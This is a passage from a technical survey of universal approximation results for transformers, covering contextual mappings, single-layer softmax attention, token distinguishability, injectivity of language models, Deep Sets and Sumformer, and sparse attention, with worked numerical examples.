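In the first input, the token 0 rises by $4 \times (0.75 - 0) = 3$. It is now the maximum, and 0.75 is the minimum. The layer for 0.75 then raises the token 0.75 by $4 \times (3 - 0.75) = 9$. A raised token is at least 1, which is above the range the remaining layers act on, so no later layer in the sweep moves it.

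The largest entries are now 9.75 and 3.5, and each identifies its input. For two tokens $l_1 < l_2$ and $\delta = 0.25$, the largest entry is $l_2 + 12(l_2 - l_1)$. The second term is a whole number, so the part after the decimal point is $l_2$ and the whole part is 12 times the gap. In 9.75, the larger token is 0.75 and the gap is $9/12 = 0.75$, so the smaller token is 0. The four other pairs of different tokens give 3.25, 3.75, 6.5 and 6.75.

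The same decoding works for longer inputs. With $\delta = 0.1$ and three tokens $l_1 < l_2 < l_3$, the largest entry after the sweep is

$$l_3 + 10(l_2 - l_3) + 100(l_1 - l_2) + 1000(l_3 - l_1).$$

The tokens 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8 give 666.8. All terms but the first are whole numbers, so the digit after the decimal point gives $l_3 = 0.8$. Subtracting 0.8 leaves 666. The third and fourth terms are multiples of 10, so the last digit of 666 determines the second term. That term must be $-4$, so $l_2 = 0.4$. The next digit gives $l_1$ in the same way. Yun and colleagues' general proof uses the same argument with $\delta^{-d}$ in place of 10.

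The smaller entries do not always identify the input. The smallest token shifts first, by an amount that depends only on the maximum and the minimum. For example, the token 0.1 rises to 7.1 in both $(0.1, 0.4, 0.8)$ and $(0.1, 0.5, 0.8)$, so its new value gives no information about the middle token.

A last attention layer corrects this by adding $\delta^{-(n+1)}$ times the largest entry to every token. Its single head has threshold 0 and all the entries are positive, so the head returns the maximum to every token. In the two-token example the factor is 64, so each token gains $64 \times 9.75 = 624$ in the first input and $64 \times 3.5 = 224$ in the second, which gives the codes in the bottom row of the table. In the three-token example the factor is 10,000, and the token 0.1 gets the code 6,668,007.1 beside 0.4 and 6,578,007.1 beside 0.5.

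The factor is large enough to keep the codes of different inputs apart. With $\delta = 0.25$, the largest entries of two inputs differ by at least 0.25, so the last layer adds amounts that differ by at least $64 \times 0.25 = 16$. The entries before that layer are all below 16, so the codes of the two inputs cannot overlap.

When tokens have more than one entry, the construction first combines the entries into a single number, $z_1 + \delta^{-1}z_2 + \dots + \delta^{-(d-1)}z_d$, which works like writing digits side by side. With $\delta = 0.1$, the token $(0.3, 0.7)$ becomes 7.3. The construction uses one layer for each of the $\delta^{-d}$ possible tokens, plus the last layer. For any given input, almost all of these layers do nothing. With $d = 4$, $n = 10$ and $\delta = 0.1$, only ten of the 10,000 shifting layers have any effect.

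### Repeated tokens

The construction records which values occur but not how often, because equal tokens fall in the same interval and always move together. With $\delta = 0.1$, the input $(0.1, 0.1, 0.8)$ becomes $(7.1, 7.1, 63.8)$ after the sweep, and $(0.1, 0.8, 0.8)$ becomes $(7.1, 63.8, 63.8)$. The largest entry is 63.8 in both cases, so the last layer adds the same amount to both. The token 0.1 therefore receives the same code in two inputs that are not reorderings of each other.

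Inputs with repeated tokens don't interfere with the codes of other inputs. Each additional distinct token multiplies the size of the largest entry, and an input with repeats behaves like a shorter one, so its largest entry is smaller. With $\delta = 0.1$ and three tokens, the largest entry after the sweep is at most 81.9 for inputs with a repeat and always exceeds 90 for inputs without one. The feed-forward layers can therefore map the low codes of inputs with repeats to zero.

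Zero is usually the wrong output, but when $\delta$ is small these inputs fill too little volume to affect the average error much. Words often repeat in text, and positional encodings distinguish the copies.

### Why one hardmax layer is not enough

According to Kajitsuka and Sato, Kim and colleagues (2023) reduced the number of attention layers for storing a finite set of inputs to $2n$. When $d = 4$, $n = 10$ and $\delta = 0.1$, that is 20 layers instead of 10,001. Both constructions treat softmax as an approximation to hardmax. Kajitsuka and Sato proved that a single hardmax layer cannot be a contextual mapping, however many heads it has, so hardmax requires more than one layer.

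Their proof uses tokens that are all multiples of one fixed vector. When a head updates a given token, the scores of all the tokens are therefore proportional to their multipliers. The token with the largest or smallest multiplier gets the highest score, depending on the sign of the proportionality factor, and the tokens in between have no influence. Kajitsuka and Sato's example is a pair of three-token inputs that differ only in the middle token.

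If a head gives every token the same score, hardmax splits the weight equally and returns the plain average. The average would separate that pair, but it can't separate $(1, 3, 6, 8)$ from $(1, 4, 5, 8)$, which have the same smallest token, largest token and average, 4.5. When a hardmax head updates the token 1, it returns the value of 1, the value of 8 or the average value, and each is the same for both inputs. Adding more heads doesn't separate the inputs, because the results being summed are the same for both.

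The selective shift avoids the problem by using many layers. Each time it raises a token, that token becomes the new maximum and the next-smallest token becomes the new minimum, so every token is an extreme at some point in the sweep.

### One softmax layer and the Boltzmann operator

Softmax gives every token some weight, so the tokens in the middle always have an effect. Take one head with all its weights equal to 1, and let it update the token 1 in the two inputs above. The scores are the tokens themselves, and the head returns

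$$\frac{1e^1 + 3e^3 + 6e^6 + 8e^8}{e^1 + e^3 + e^6 + e^8} = 7.728 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1e^1 + 4e^4 + 5e^5 + 8e^8}{e^1 + e^4 + e^5 + e^8} = 7.786.$$

A single softmax head therefore separates two inputs that no number of hardmax heads in one layer can separate. Larger scores make softmax more like hardmax and shrink the difference between the two results. The difference is only 0.00009 when the scores are five times as large, and 0.000000004 when they are ten times as large.

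Kajitsuka and Sato proved that one softmax attention layer with one head can give every token a code for the whole input, for any finite set of inputs, if no input contains the same token twice and no token is zero. The head can have size 1, and its query, key and value matrices can all have rank 1, so each uses only one number computed from the token.

The proof rests on the Boltzmann operator, which takes a list of numbers and returns their average under their own softmax weights:

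$$\mathrm{boltz}(a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i\,\frac{e^{a_i}}{\sum_{k} e^{a_k}}.$$

Attention computes this operator up to a factor. The head projects every token to a single number $x_k$, along a direction that keeps different tokens different. The score of token $k$ for a token $t$ is $\lambda t x_k$, where the weights determine $\lambda$. The head returns the softmax average of the $x_k$, and multiplying that average by $\lambda t$ gives the softmax average of the scores, which is $\mathrm{boltz}$ of the scores. If $t$ occurs in two inputs, the factor $\lambda t$ is the same in both, so the head gives $t$ different results exactly when $\mathrm{boltz}$ differs between the two lists of scores. A zero token causes trouble here because its scores are all zero, so the head returns the plain average of the $x_k$.

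It remains to show that $\mathrm{boltz}$ gives different lists different results. If the largest entries differ and are far enough apart, this is easy, because the operator is close to the maximum. The harder case is when the largest entries are equal, as in Kajitsuka and Sato's example of $(8, 6, 5)$ and $(8, 3, 1)$. The results are 7.646 and 7.960, so the list with the smaller entries has the larger result. An entry that lies $x$ below the maximum lowers the average by about $xe^{-x}$. For $x$ above 1, this effect shrinks as $x$ grows, because the entry's weight falls exponentially.

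Suppose both lists are in decreasing order and first differ at some position. If the gaps between entries are large enough, the difference at that position outweighs any later differences, much as the first differing digit determines which of two decimals is larger. Kajitsuka and Sato show that gaps of more than $2\ln n + 3$ (about 5.2 for three tokens and 7.6 for ten) suffice. Large weights can spread the scores this far apart. The two results then differ by more than $(\ln n)^2 e^{-2r}$, where $r$ bounds the size of the scores.

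The skip connection forms the code by adding the head's output to the token's own vector. Kajitsuka and Sato scale the output to less than a quarter of the smallest distance between two different tokens. Different tokens then stay well apart, and the small addition distinguishes occurrences of the same token in different inputs. *Standard Transformers Achieve the Minimax Rate in Nonparametric Regression with $C^{s,\lambda}$ Targets* (2026) also splits the code into two parts, computing a token identifier with a feed-forward block and a sequence identifier with a transformer.

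With only one layer, the codes can lie extremely close together. Yun and colleagues' codes are enormous numbers at least $\delta$ apart. Kajitsuka and Sato's codes are barely larger than the tokens, but the distance their theorem guarantees between codes shrinks exponentially with the fourth power of the number of different tokens. For inputs of three tokens drawn from the ten values 0.1, 0.2, …, 1, their formula gives a distance of about $10^{-2{,}600{,}000}$. This lower bound has to hold for every set of inputs over those tokens, and actual gaps can be much wider, as the example with 7.728 and 7.786 shows. But a feed-forward layer after such a mapping may still need very large weights to separate the codes.

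Adding one feed-forward layer before the attention layer to round the input, and one after it to look up the output, gives a universal approximator for permutation equivariant functions, again in terms of average error. Kajitsuka and Sato leave open whether the rounding layer is necessary. Their mapping also works with masked attention, in which some tokens cannot attend to others, and positional encodings extend their storage result to inputs with repeated tokens. Other papers now reuse the mapping. For example, *Approximation Error Upper and Lower Bounds for Hölder Class with Transformers* (2026) applies it directly to the points of a grid.

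Kajitsuka and Sato also trained transformers with this rank-1 attention on CoNLL-2003, a dataset in which each word has a label such as person or place. A one-layer model reached 98.7% training accuracy after 800 epochs, and three- and six-layer models learned much faster. Rank-1 attention can therefore fit real data, but the experiment does not test whether the trained attention layer is a contextual mapping, because many words in such a dataset can be labeled with little context.

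### A condition that needs no construction

Both proofs so far use explicit weights for one kind of attention. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A unified framework on the universal approximation of transformer-type architectures*, instead ask what any kind of attention must provide. They state one condition for each type of layer and assume that each token has at least two entries.

The feed-forward layers must meet a mild condition, which nearly all those in use satisfy. The family of functions they can compute must include one that is not affine (a linear map plus a constant) and whose output changes by at most a constant times the change in its input. If the family contains $h(x)$, it must also contain $W h(Ax - b)$ for all matrices $W$ and $A$ and all vectors $b$. An earlier theorem by the same group implies that a deep enough stack of such layers, with skip connections, can move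 any finite set of distinct vectors as close as desired to any chosen targets.

Cheng and colleagues require attention to satisfy a condition they call token distinguishability. For any finite set of inputs in which no input contains a repeated token, there must be a stack of attention layers after which any two inputs that are not reorderings of each other have no token vector in common. This is a contextual mapping that uses vectors instead of single numbers and doesn't require them to be a minimum distance apart.

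Their first theorem is that the two conditions together give universal approximation in the $L^p$ distance. The proof has the same stages as Yun and colleagues' proof, but it uses token distinguishability instead of the explicit contextual mapping.

If the attention layer is analytic in its weights, the second theorem lets us check distinguishability on sets of two instead of finite sets of every size. A function is analytic if, near every point, it equals a convergent power series. Polynomials and exponentials are analytic, as are sums, products and compositions of analytic functions, and quotients whose denominator is never zero. Softmax attention is analytic because it is built from these functions and operations. ReLU is not analytic because it has a corner at zero.

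Pairs are enough because an analytic function on a connected region is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of volume zero. ReLU shows how this can fail without analyticity, since it is zero on half the line and positive on the other half. For two inputs $X_i$ and $X_j$ and a stack of attention layers $g$ with weights $\theta$, define

$$\Pi_{ij}(\theta) = \prod_{k,\,l} \left\lVert g(X_i;\theta)_k - g(X_j;\theta)_l \right\rVert^2,$$

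where $k$ and $l$ run over all token positions. The product is zero exactly when some token vector of the first input coincides with one of the second. It is also analytic in $\theta$. If even one setting of the weights separates the two inputs, the product is not zero everywhere, so the settings that fail to separate them have volume zero.

A finite set of inputs has finitely many pairs. For example, the 120 unordered inputs of three different tokens from a grid of ten values form 7,140 pairs. The weights that fail to separate a given pair form a set of volume zero, and 7,140 such sets together still have volume zero. Almost every setting of the weights therefore separates all the pairs at once, even if the proof used a different setting for each pair.

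The inputs $(1, 3, 6, 8)$ and $(1, 4, 5, 8)$ illustrate this with a single weight, $\lambda$, that multiplies the scores. At $\lambda = 0$, the head's output for token 1 is the plain average, 4.5, in both inputs, but at $\lambda = 1$ the two outputs differ by 0.058. The difference is an analytic function of $\lambda$ that is not zero everywhere, so its zeros are isolated, and a $\lambda$ chosen at random from an interval gives token 1 different outputs in the two inputs with probability one.

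If $m$ attention layers suffice for every pair, the same $m$ suffices for every finite set. Cheng and colleagues check the pair condition for one layer of softmax attention, among other designs, and so prove universality with a single attention layer without constructing its weights. Their argument doesn't show how far apart the resulting vectors are, whereas Kajitsuka and Sato's gives a bound on the distance, though a tiny one.

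### When distinguishability fails

How much a failure matters depends on the volume of inputs it affects. Cheng and colleagues describe an extreme case in which every available stack of attention layers gives some token the same vector across a set of inputs with positive volume. The feed-forward layers then produce the same output for that token throughout the set. If the target varies on the set, adding layers cannot remove the error.

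With skip connections, a token would normally keep its own value, so a more realistic failure is that it receives no information about its neighbours. Suppose the input is two tokens, each a single number between 0 and 1, and the target output at the first position is the value of the second token. If the network's first output depends only on the first token, the best it can do is always return 0.5. Its $L^2$ error is then $\sqrt{1/12}$, or about 0.29, however many feed-forward layers it has.

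A failure on a set of volume zero does not affect the theorem. For example, a single softmax layer without biases outputs only the average of the values at a zero token, so it cannot separate the occurrences of 0 in $(0, 0.1, 0.4)$ and $(0, 0.2, 0.3)$. Cheng and colleagues exclude inputs that contain a zero token, which form a set of volume zero. Their token distinguishability condition is therefore sufficient for universal approximation but stronger than necessary.

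### Codes in actual language models

Yun and colleagues doubted that practical transformers, with their fixed depth, implement exact contextual mappings. They thought something similar might occur, and pointed to visualisations by Coenen and colleagues (2019) in which a word's vectors from different sentences cluster by meaning.

In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) later used the analytic argument to prove a closely related property for decoders. They consider the vector at a prompt's last token, from which the model predicts the next token. For any two different prompts, they construct one setting of the weights that gives the prompts different vectors. If the prompts differ before the last position, for instance, one attention head can attend almost entirely to the first mismatch. By the analytic argument, the existence of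 one such setting implies that the settings that give both prompts the same vector have volume zero. There are finitely many prompts up to a given length, so random initial weights give them all different vectors with probability one.

The result also covers training, which most expressivity theorems do not. Each step of gradient descent is an analytic map on the weights that is locally invertible outside a set of volume zero, so it can stretch or bend a region of weights but cannot flatten it into a set of volume zero. The weights therefore still separate all prompts with probability one after any finite number of steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. The proof requires analytic activation functions, such as GELU, and so does not cover ReLU.

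Nikolaou and colleagues also ran billions of comparisons between prompts on six language models and found no two with the same last-token vector. With a vocabulary of 50,000 there are about $10^{47}$ prompts of ten tokens, so the tests cover a minute fraction of the cases and the general claim depends mostly on the theorem. The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, and they name quantization, which stores numbers with few bits, as one way to create collisions. At low precision, collisions between long prompts are unavoidable, because a vector of 768 numbers with 16 bits each has at most $2^{12{,}288}$ values, while there are about $2^{16{,}000}$ prompts of 1,024 tokens.

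## Attention as a feature map: what the feed-forward layer must be able to see

A contextual mapping gives every token of every input its own code, which is enough for any target function. A particular target may need less, and the least it needs follows from the order of the layers. Tokens stop interacting after the last attention layer. Let $\phi_i(X)$ be the vector that token $i$ holds at that point, and let $h$ be the function that the remaining feed-forward layers apply to each vector. These layers use the same weights at every position, so output $i$ of the network is

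$$g_i(X) = h(\phi_i(X)).$$

The feature map is the map $\phi_i$ from the whole input to one vector. It consists of every layer up to this point, including the skip connections and any earlier feed-forward layers.

In work on efficient attention, "feature map" usually means a function that turns a single query or key into a longer vector. A dot product of two such vectors, which Cheng and colleagues write as $k(x,y)=\varphi(x)^\top\varphi(y)$, then replaces the exponential $\exp(x^\top y)$ in softmax. Unlike $\phi_i$, which takes all $n$ tokens as input, this $\varphi$ takes only one.

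### What a feature map must keep apart

Suppose the feature map gives two inputs $X$ and $X'$ the same vector at position $i$. Then $h$ gives both the same output, whatever its weights. If the target prescribes $f_i(X)$ for one and $f_i(X')$ for the other, at least one of the two errors is half the distance between these values or more. No $h$ can reproduce the target exactly unless

$$\phi_i(X) = \phi_j(X') \;\Longrightarrow\; f_i(X) = f_j(X')$$

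for all inputs and all positions. The positions $i$ and $j$ can differ because all positions share the same $h$.

Conversely, if the condition is met, the target prescribes a single output $h(v)$ for each vector $v$ that occurs. If the target and the feature map are continuous and the inputs form a closed and bounded set, $h$ is continuous on the vectors that occur, and by the classical theorem a wide enough feed-forward layer approximates it to any worst-case tolerance. For a fixed feature map, the feed-forward layers can therefore approximate a continuous target if and only if the target has the same output wherever the feature map produces the same vector.

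Abbasi and Hooshmand summarize the results on more efficient forms of attention by saying that a design remains universal as long as it preserves "global information routing". The condition above makes that phrase precise, but it does not limit how large or steep $h$ has to be.

### From merged inputs to subsets

A target's output may depend on any of the $2^n$ subsets of the $n$ tokens, such as a single token or tokens 1 and 3. *The Effect of Attention Head Count on Transformer Approximation* (2025) builds its targets from minima over chosen subsets, and such targets can approximate every continuous function from a sequence to a vector. A universal approximator must handle all of these targets, but this does not by itself imply that attention must give the feed-forward layer access to every subset of the inputs.

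Three bits are enough to test this. Let each of the tokens $x_1, x_2, x_3$ be 0 or 1, which gives eight inputs and $2^8 = 256$ Boolean functions of them. Suppose attention outputs a single number, and a lookup table then maps each value of that number to 0 or 1. If the number takes $v$ different values across the eight inputs, the table can produce $2^v$ functions.

| Number after attention | Values it takes | Functions a lookup can compute |
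|---|---|---|
| Average of $x_1$, $2x_2$ and $4x_3$ | 8 | 256 |
| Average of $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ | 4 | 16 |
| Average of $x_1$ and $4x_3$ | 4 | 16 |

With positional encodings, an earlier feed-forward layer can multiply the three tokens by 1, 2 and 4. The average of the results is then one third of the number with binary digits $x_3x_2x_1$, so only the input $(1, 0, 1)$ gives $5/3$.

The plain average depends on every token, but only through the number of ones. It merges $(1,0,0)$ with $(0,0,1)$, leaving the 16 symmetric functions, such as MAJORITY. Leaving out token 2 merges $(1,0,0)$ with $(1,1,0)$ and leaves the 16 functions that do not depend on $x_2$, such as the XOR of $x_1$ and $x_3$. Only the two constant functions are in both groups.

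The claim is therefore correct as a statement about information. But attention does not have to compute a separate feature for each subset, because the same weighted average works for all eight. Of the 256 functions it allows, 2 are constant, 6 depend on exactly one bit, 30 on exactly two and 218 on all three.

Counting $2^n$ subsets also overstates what attention has to do. If a feature map suffices for the $n$ targets that each copy one token to the output, it suffices for every other target too. Any two different inputs differ in some token, and the target that copies this token has different values on them, so the feature map must give them different features. The feature map is therefore injective, and every target is a function of the features.

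The weights are chosen after the target, so a network only has to keep the information that the target requires. If the target ignores $x_2$, for example, the average of $x_1$ and $4x_3$ is enough. Universality requires a suitable feature map for each target, and some targets, such as $x_1 + 2x_2 + 4x_3$, require all the information in the input. Yun and colleagues state their contextual-mapping condition for whole inputs, without reference to subsets.

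### Three meanings of access

Access to a subset can mean that the token's vector contains the information, that a head can put its attention weight on that subset, or that the feed-forward layer can read off the required quantity with little computation. The factorisation argument concerns only the first of these meanings.

Information contained in a language model's internal vectors can be hard to extract. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different prompts almost surely have different last-token vectors. They also built an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers a prompt from a model's internal vectors. In a decoder, the vector at position $t$ depends only on the first $t$ tokens, so once SIPIT knows the first $t-1$, it tries vocabulary items at position $t$ until one reproduces the observed vector. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a prompt of 20 tokens takes at most a million trials, although there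 are about $10^{94}$ such prompts. However, SIPIT needs the vectors at all positions. The last vector alone determines the prompt in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient way of decoding it to future work.

The size of the feed-forward layer also depends on the target function. For example, the PARITY function on 20 bits reports whether the number of ones is even. A hidden layer of 20 ReLU units can compute it from the count of ones. The binary code $x_1 + 2x_2 + 4x_3 + \dots$ contains more information than the count, but a single hidden layer needs at least 524,287 ReLU units to compute PARITY from it. Such a layer computes a piecewise linear function with at most one more piece than it has units. The values of PARITY at three successive codes never lie on a straight line, so each piece can fit at most two of the $2^{20}$ codes. A deeper network can compute PARITY from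 the code with far fewer units by removing one binary digit at a time.

If features of subsets are computed in advance, the feed-forward layer does not have to detect interactions within those subsets. Wagstaff, Fuchs and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Approximation of Functions on Sets*, give the example of judging whether a set of ingredients goes together. A function that processes one ingredient at a time cannot detect that garlic clashes with vanilla, so the function applied to the sum of its outputs has to do so. A function of two ingredients can detect the clash directly.

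Janossy pooling is a family of designs that apply one function to every ordered selection of $k$ elements and add up the results. For ten elements, the sum has 10 terms if $k=1$, 90 if $k=2$ and 3,628,800 if $k=10$. Self-attention resembles the case $k=2$, since it compares tokens in pairs. A larger $k$ makes interactions between elements easier to capture, but the sum takes more computation, and most designs in use stop at pairs.

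### Selecting a subset through the weights

A head does not have to select a subset of tokens to preserve the information in it, and selecting the subset does not guarantee that the information is preserved. In the three-bit example, the average of $x_1$, $2x_2$ and $4x_3$ gives every token a weight of $1/3$, but it determines every function of $x_1$ and $x_3$. If the head instead selects tokens 1 and 3 with weights of $1/2$, it returns $(x_1+x_3)/2$, which is $1/2$ both when $x_1=1, x_3=0$ and when $x_1=0, x_3=1$.

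Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2023) isolate selection in a task called sparse averaging, where each token contains a list of $q$ positions and must output the average of the vectors at those positions. For any such list, the attention head has to spread its weight evenly over the listed tokens and give the others almost none. According to *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers*, a single attention unit can do this if and only if its embedding dimension is at least on the order of $q$. An ordinary fully connected network needs a first hidden layer whose width is at least proportional to the size of the whole input.

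A more general question is which patterns of attention weights a transformer can produce. Fraiman (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers for Contextual Relations*, represents a text with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$ as a probability distribution that puts mass $1/n$ on each token's vector. This places texts of every length in one space, where the Wasserstein distance, the least work needed to move the mass of one distribution onto another, measures how far apart two texts are.

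A conditional relation assigns to each token of one text a distribution over the tokens of another text or, in self-attention, of the same text. Fraiman proved that encoders followed by softmax attention weights can approximate any continuous map from texts to such relations. The converse also holds, so these are exactly the maps that the weights can approximate. One block can approximate every entry of the attention matrix for all texts whose tokens are at least some fixed distance $\delta$ apart.

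Softmax fixes the total weight each token gives out but not the total it receives, so two tokens can both put almost all their weight on the first token. Sinkhorn normalisation rescales the rows and columns of the weight matrix in turn until both have prescribed sums. This rules out that pattern when the tokens must receive equal totals. Fraiman showed that replacing the final softmax with Sinkhorn normalisation makes it possible to approximate every continuous rule for joint relations, where both totals are prescribed.

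The theorem covers only continuous selection rules. A rule that puts all the weight on the token with the largest first entry is not continuous, because a small change in the first entries can move all the weight to a token with a different second entry. Representing a text as a distribution over tokens also discards its length. Without positional encodings, "dog bites" and "dog bites dog bites" have the same distribution, and a softmax encoder cannot distinguish them either, because duplicating every token leaves each weighted average unchanged.

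Fraiman's theorem is about the weights, but the feed-forward layer receives the average they produce. Even when the weights can be chosen freely, different inputs can produce the same average, as the example of tokens 1 and 3 shows.

### How much one code can hold

A code for $n$ bits needs $2^n$ different values, so the precision it requires grows with $n$. Single-precision arithmetic can represent every whole number up to $2^{24} = 16{,}777{,}216$. With 25 bits, the input in which only $x_1$ and $x_{25}$ are 1 has the binary code $16{,}777{,}217$, which rounds to $16{,}777{,}216$, the code of the same input with $x_1 = 0$. In the 16-bit format bfloat16, the same happens with 9 bits, because 257 rounds to 256.

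Using the whole vector lets longer inputs have distinct vectors, but only up to a limit. With 768 numbers of 16 bits each and a vocabulary of 50,000, some inputs must share a vector once they are longer than 787 tokens.

Wagstaff and colleagues give an extreme example of encoding a set as a single number. They number the possible elements and sum $4^{-c}$ over the numbers $c$ of the elements in the set. The base-4 digits of the sum show exactly which elements are present, even if there are infinitely many candidates. If the elements are greyscale images of 256 by 256 pixels, there are $2^{2^{19}}$ candidates, and adding the image numbered $2^{2^{16}}$ to the set changes the sum by $4^{-2^{2^{16}}}$, which is too small for any hardware to detect.

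Real-valued inputs add an obstruction that unlimited precision does not remove. The input has $dn$ coordinates and a token's vector has $d$, so for $n \ge 2$ no continuous map from inputs to token vectors is one-to-one. In the smallest case, the input is two tokens of one number each, and $g$ is any continuous real-valued function on the unit square. Take the difference between the values of $g$ at two opposite points of the inscribed circle. Rotating the points by half a turn swaps them and reverses the sign of the difference, so the difference must be zero somewhere along the way. There, $g$ has the same value at two inputs a distance of 1 apart. The Borsuk–Ulam theorem extends this argument to all $d$ and $n \ge 2$.

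A continuous feature map therefore cannot distinguish all inputs in the unit cube, and it maps some inputs that are far apart to the same value. This alone does not rule out universal approximation, because the target's output at each position also has only $d$ coordinates. A feature map that computed the target directly would satisfy the condition and leave $h$ nothing to compute. The obstruction matters when the same feature map must be used for every target, or when the form of the attention layer restricts the available feature maps.

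Yun and colleagues compute the code the same way for every target. They avoid the obstruction by first rounding the input to one of finitely many points, each of which can have a different code. For example, with two one-number tokens and $\delta = 0.1$, the code can be ten times the first entry plus the second, so the rounded input $(0.4, 0.1)$ has the code 4.1.

The obstruction returns when a real network replaces exact rounding with steep ramps. As the first token crosses 0.5, the code must move from 4.1 to 5.1, passing through the codes of nine other cells, from 4.2 to 5.0. Inputs on the ramp can therefore receive the outputs of those cells, which is acceptable only if the error is averaged over the inputs.

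### Sums as feature maps

The simplest way for attention to collect information is to give every token the same weight, so that the head returns a plain average. If an earlier feed-forward layer has replaced each token $x_k$ by a vector $\beta(x_k)$, the average contains the sum of these vectors. Deep Sets, an architecture for unordered data that Zaheer and colleagues proposed in 2017, computes functions of the form

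$$\rho\!\left(\sum_{k=1}^{n} \beta(x_k)\right).$$

The number of coordinates in the sum is the latent dimension.

For $n$ tokens that are single numbers, Wagstaff and colleagues proved that a latent dimension of $n$ is sufficient and necessary for continuous $\beta$ and $\rho$ to represent every continuous function that ignores the order of its inputs. The map $\beta(x) = (x, x^2, \dots, x^n)$ is sufficient because the sums of the first $n$ powers determine the $n$ numbers up to order. With two tokens, the sums for $(0.9, 0.1)$ are 1 and 0.82, and no other pair has both. With three tokens, two powers are not enough, because $(0.1, 0.5, 0.6)$ and $(0.2, 0.3, 0.7)$ both have sum 1.2 and sum of squares 0.62. Their sums of cubes differ, at 0.342 and 0.378.

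The proof that a smaller latent dimension fails is short for two tokens. Let the tokens lie between $-1$ and 1, let the target be $|x_1 - x_2| - 1$, and let $\beta$ return one number. Since $\beta$ is continuous, there is some $t$ at which $\beta(t)$ is halfway between $\beta(-1)$ and $\beta(1)$. Then

$$\beta(t) + \beta(t) = \beta(-1) + \beta(1),$$

so the sum merges the inputs $(t, t)$ and $(-1, 1)$. The target is $-1$ on the first and 1 on the second, and every $\rho$ has an error of at least 1 on one of them. A network that always returned 0 would do equally well in the worst case. For larger $n$, Wagstaff and colleagues sort the tokens, alternately add and subtract them, and use the Borsuk–Ulam theorem to find the merged inputs.

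Many targets need far fewer dimensions. *On the Limitations of Representing Functions on Sets* (2019), an earlier paper by the same group, mentions the mean, which needs only one. The maximum needs $n$ dimensions for an exact representation but only one for an approximation, because

$$\max_k x_k \;\le\; \frac{1}{a}\log\sum_{k=1}^{n} e^{a x_k} \;\le\; \max_k x_k + \frac{\log n}{a}.$$

With ten tokens and $a = 100$, the error is at most 0.023. For the alternating sum, approximation is as hard as exact representation.

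The same theorem limits a single softmax layer, even though its weights depend on the input. If the first token is fixed, so is its query, and each head of size $m$ returns a ratio of two sums over the tokens, with $m$ numbers in the numerator and one in the denominator. The output of $H$ heads therefore depends on the other $n-1$ tokens only through a single sum, a vector of $H(m+1)$ numbers. If $H(m+1)$ is smaller than $n-1$, there is a continuous target for which the layer does no better in the worst case than a constant, however large the feed-forward layers before and after it. For a single head of size 1, as in Kajitsuka and Sato's construction, the bound applies once there are four tokens, each a single number. Their theorem does not contradict the bound because it controls only the average error. The bound does not apply to several attention layers in a row, because they do not compute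 a single sum.

### Sumformer

Deep Sets gives one output for the whole set, while a transformer must give one per token. Alberti, Dern and colleagues (2023), in *Sumformer*, therefore pass the sum to a function that also receives the token itself:

$$S_i(X) = \psi\!\left(x_i, \Sigma\right), \qquad \Sigma = \sum_{k=1}^{n}\beta(x_k).$$

They proved that such functions can approximate every continuous permutation equivariant target in the worst-case sense. One attention layer can imitate this architecture. A feed-forward network first writes the constant 1, the token $x_i$, the vector $\beta(x_i)$ and some zeros into each token's vector. The queries and keys use only the constant, so all scores are equal and the head writes the average of the $\beta(x_k)$ into the coordinates that held zeros. The skip connection preserves $x_i$, and another feed-forward network computes $\psi$.

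If $\beta$ and $\psi$ are continuous, four feed-forward layers suffice, but the construction uses a latent dimension of

$$\binom{n+d}{d} - 1.$$

For $d = 1$ this equals $n$, in agreement with Wagstaff and colleagues. Tokens with several entries also need sums of products of different entries. For example, the token pairs $\{(0,0), (1,1)\}$ and $\{(0,1), (1,0)\}$ have the same sums of first entries, of second entries and of their squares, but the products of first and second entries sum to 1 for the first pair and 0 for the second. With $n = 10$ and $d = 4$ the formula gives 1,000 dimensions for an input of 40 numbers, and with $n = 100$ it gives about 4.6 million for an input of 400.

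It is harder to establish whether so many dimensions are necessary. In 2021, Wagstaff and colleagues knew of no useful lower bound for tokens with more than one entry. The survey *Advances in Set Function Learning* (2025) reports a later result that Deep Sets needs exponentially large width for some symmetric functions, and it suggests letting the elements interact as a remedy.

Many of these coordinates are needed because the average ignores the order of the tokens. If each token's position is encoded, the model can place the token in its own block of $d$ coordinates, with zeros elsewhere. The average is then the whole input divided by $n$, which takes $dn$ coordinates, or 40 for ten tokens of four numbers each. *The Effect of Attention Head Count on Transformer Approximation* uses such an average to give the feed-forward network the complete sequence, and the network then computes the target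 without further attention.

Alberti and colleagues also give a version with a latent dimension of 1. It rounds the tokens to a grid, so $\beta$ and $\psi$ are discontinuous, and approximating them takes exponentially many feed-forward layers. Here the worst-case guarantee does not carry over to a network with continuous activations. Let the target output at the first of three tokens be $|x_2 - x_3| - 1$. For any fixed $x_1$, a continuous one-number sum has the same value at $(x_2, x_3) = (-1, 1)$ and at $(t, t)$ for some $t$, as before. The targets at these inputs are 1 and $-1$, so the worst-case error is again at least 1. Such a network can still achieve a small average error.

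Alberti and colleagues trained small Sumformers on known functions and found that they could fit them whether $\beta$ was learned or fixed to the products used in the proof. When they increased $d$ with $n = 3$, the learned version seemed to need a latent dimension that grew exponentially, which they took as agreement with the theory. For $n = 3$, however, the theory's formula grows only as the cube of $d$. The target, $x_1 + 7x_1^2 + 3x_1(x_2 + x_3)^3$ applied to each entry separately, was also much simpler than the general case. Since $x_2 + x_3$ is the sum of all the tokens minus $x_1$, a latent dimension of $d$ is enough to represent the target exactly, so the extra dimensions must have helped with training.

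## Which forms of attention keep the property and which lose it

Sumformer is universal although attention only computes a plain average, so attention can be greatly simplified without the network losing this property. Many changes to standard attention aim to reduce computation. A standard head computes $n^2$ scores for an input of $n$ tokens, which is about 17 million for 4,096 tokens. Some designs compute fewer scores, some avoid computing them one by one, and some change how the network handles token order.

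### Sparse attention

In sparse attention, token $k$ attends only to a chosen set of tokens, and softmax normalises over that set. The sets can change from layer to layer in a repeating cycle of $p$ patterns. Yun, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *O(n) Connections are Expressive Enough*, proved that such networks are universal approximators if the patterns meet three conditions:

1. Every token attends to itself.
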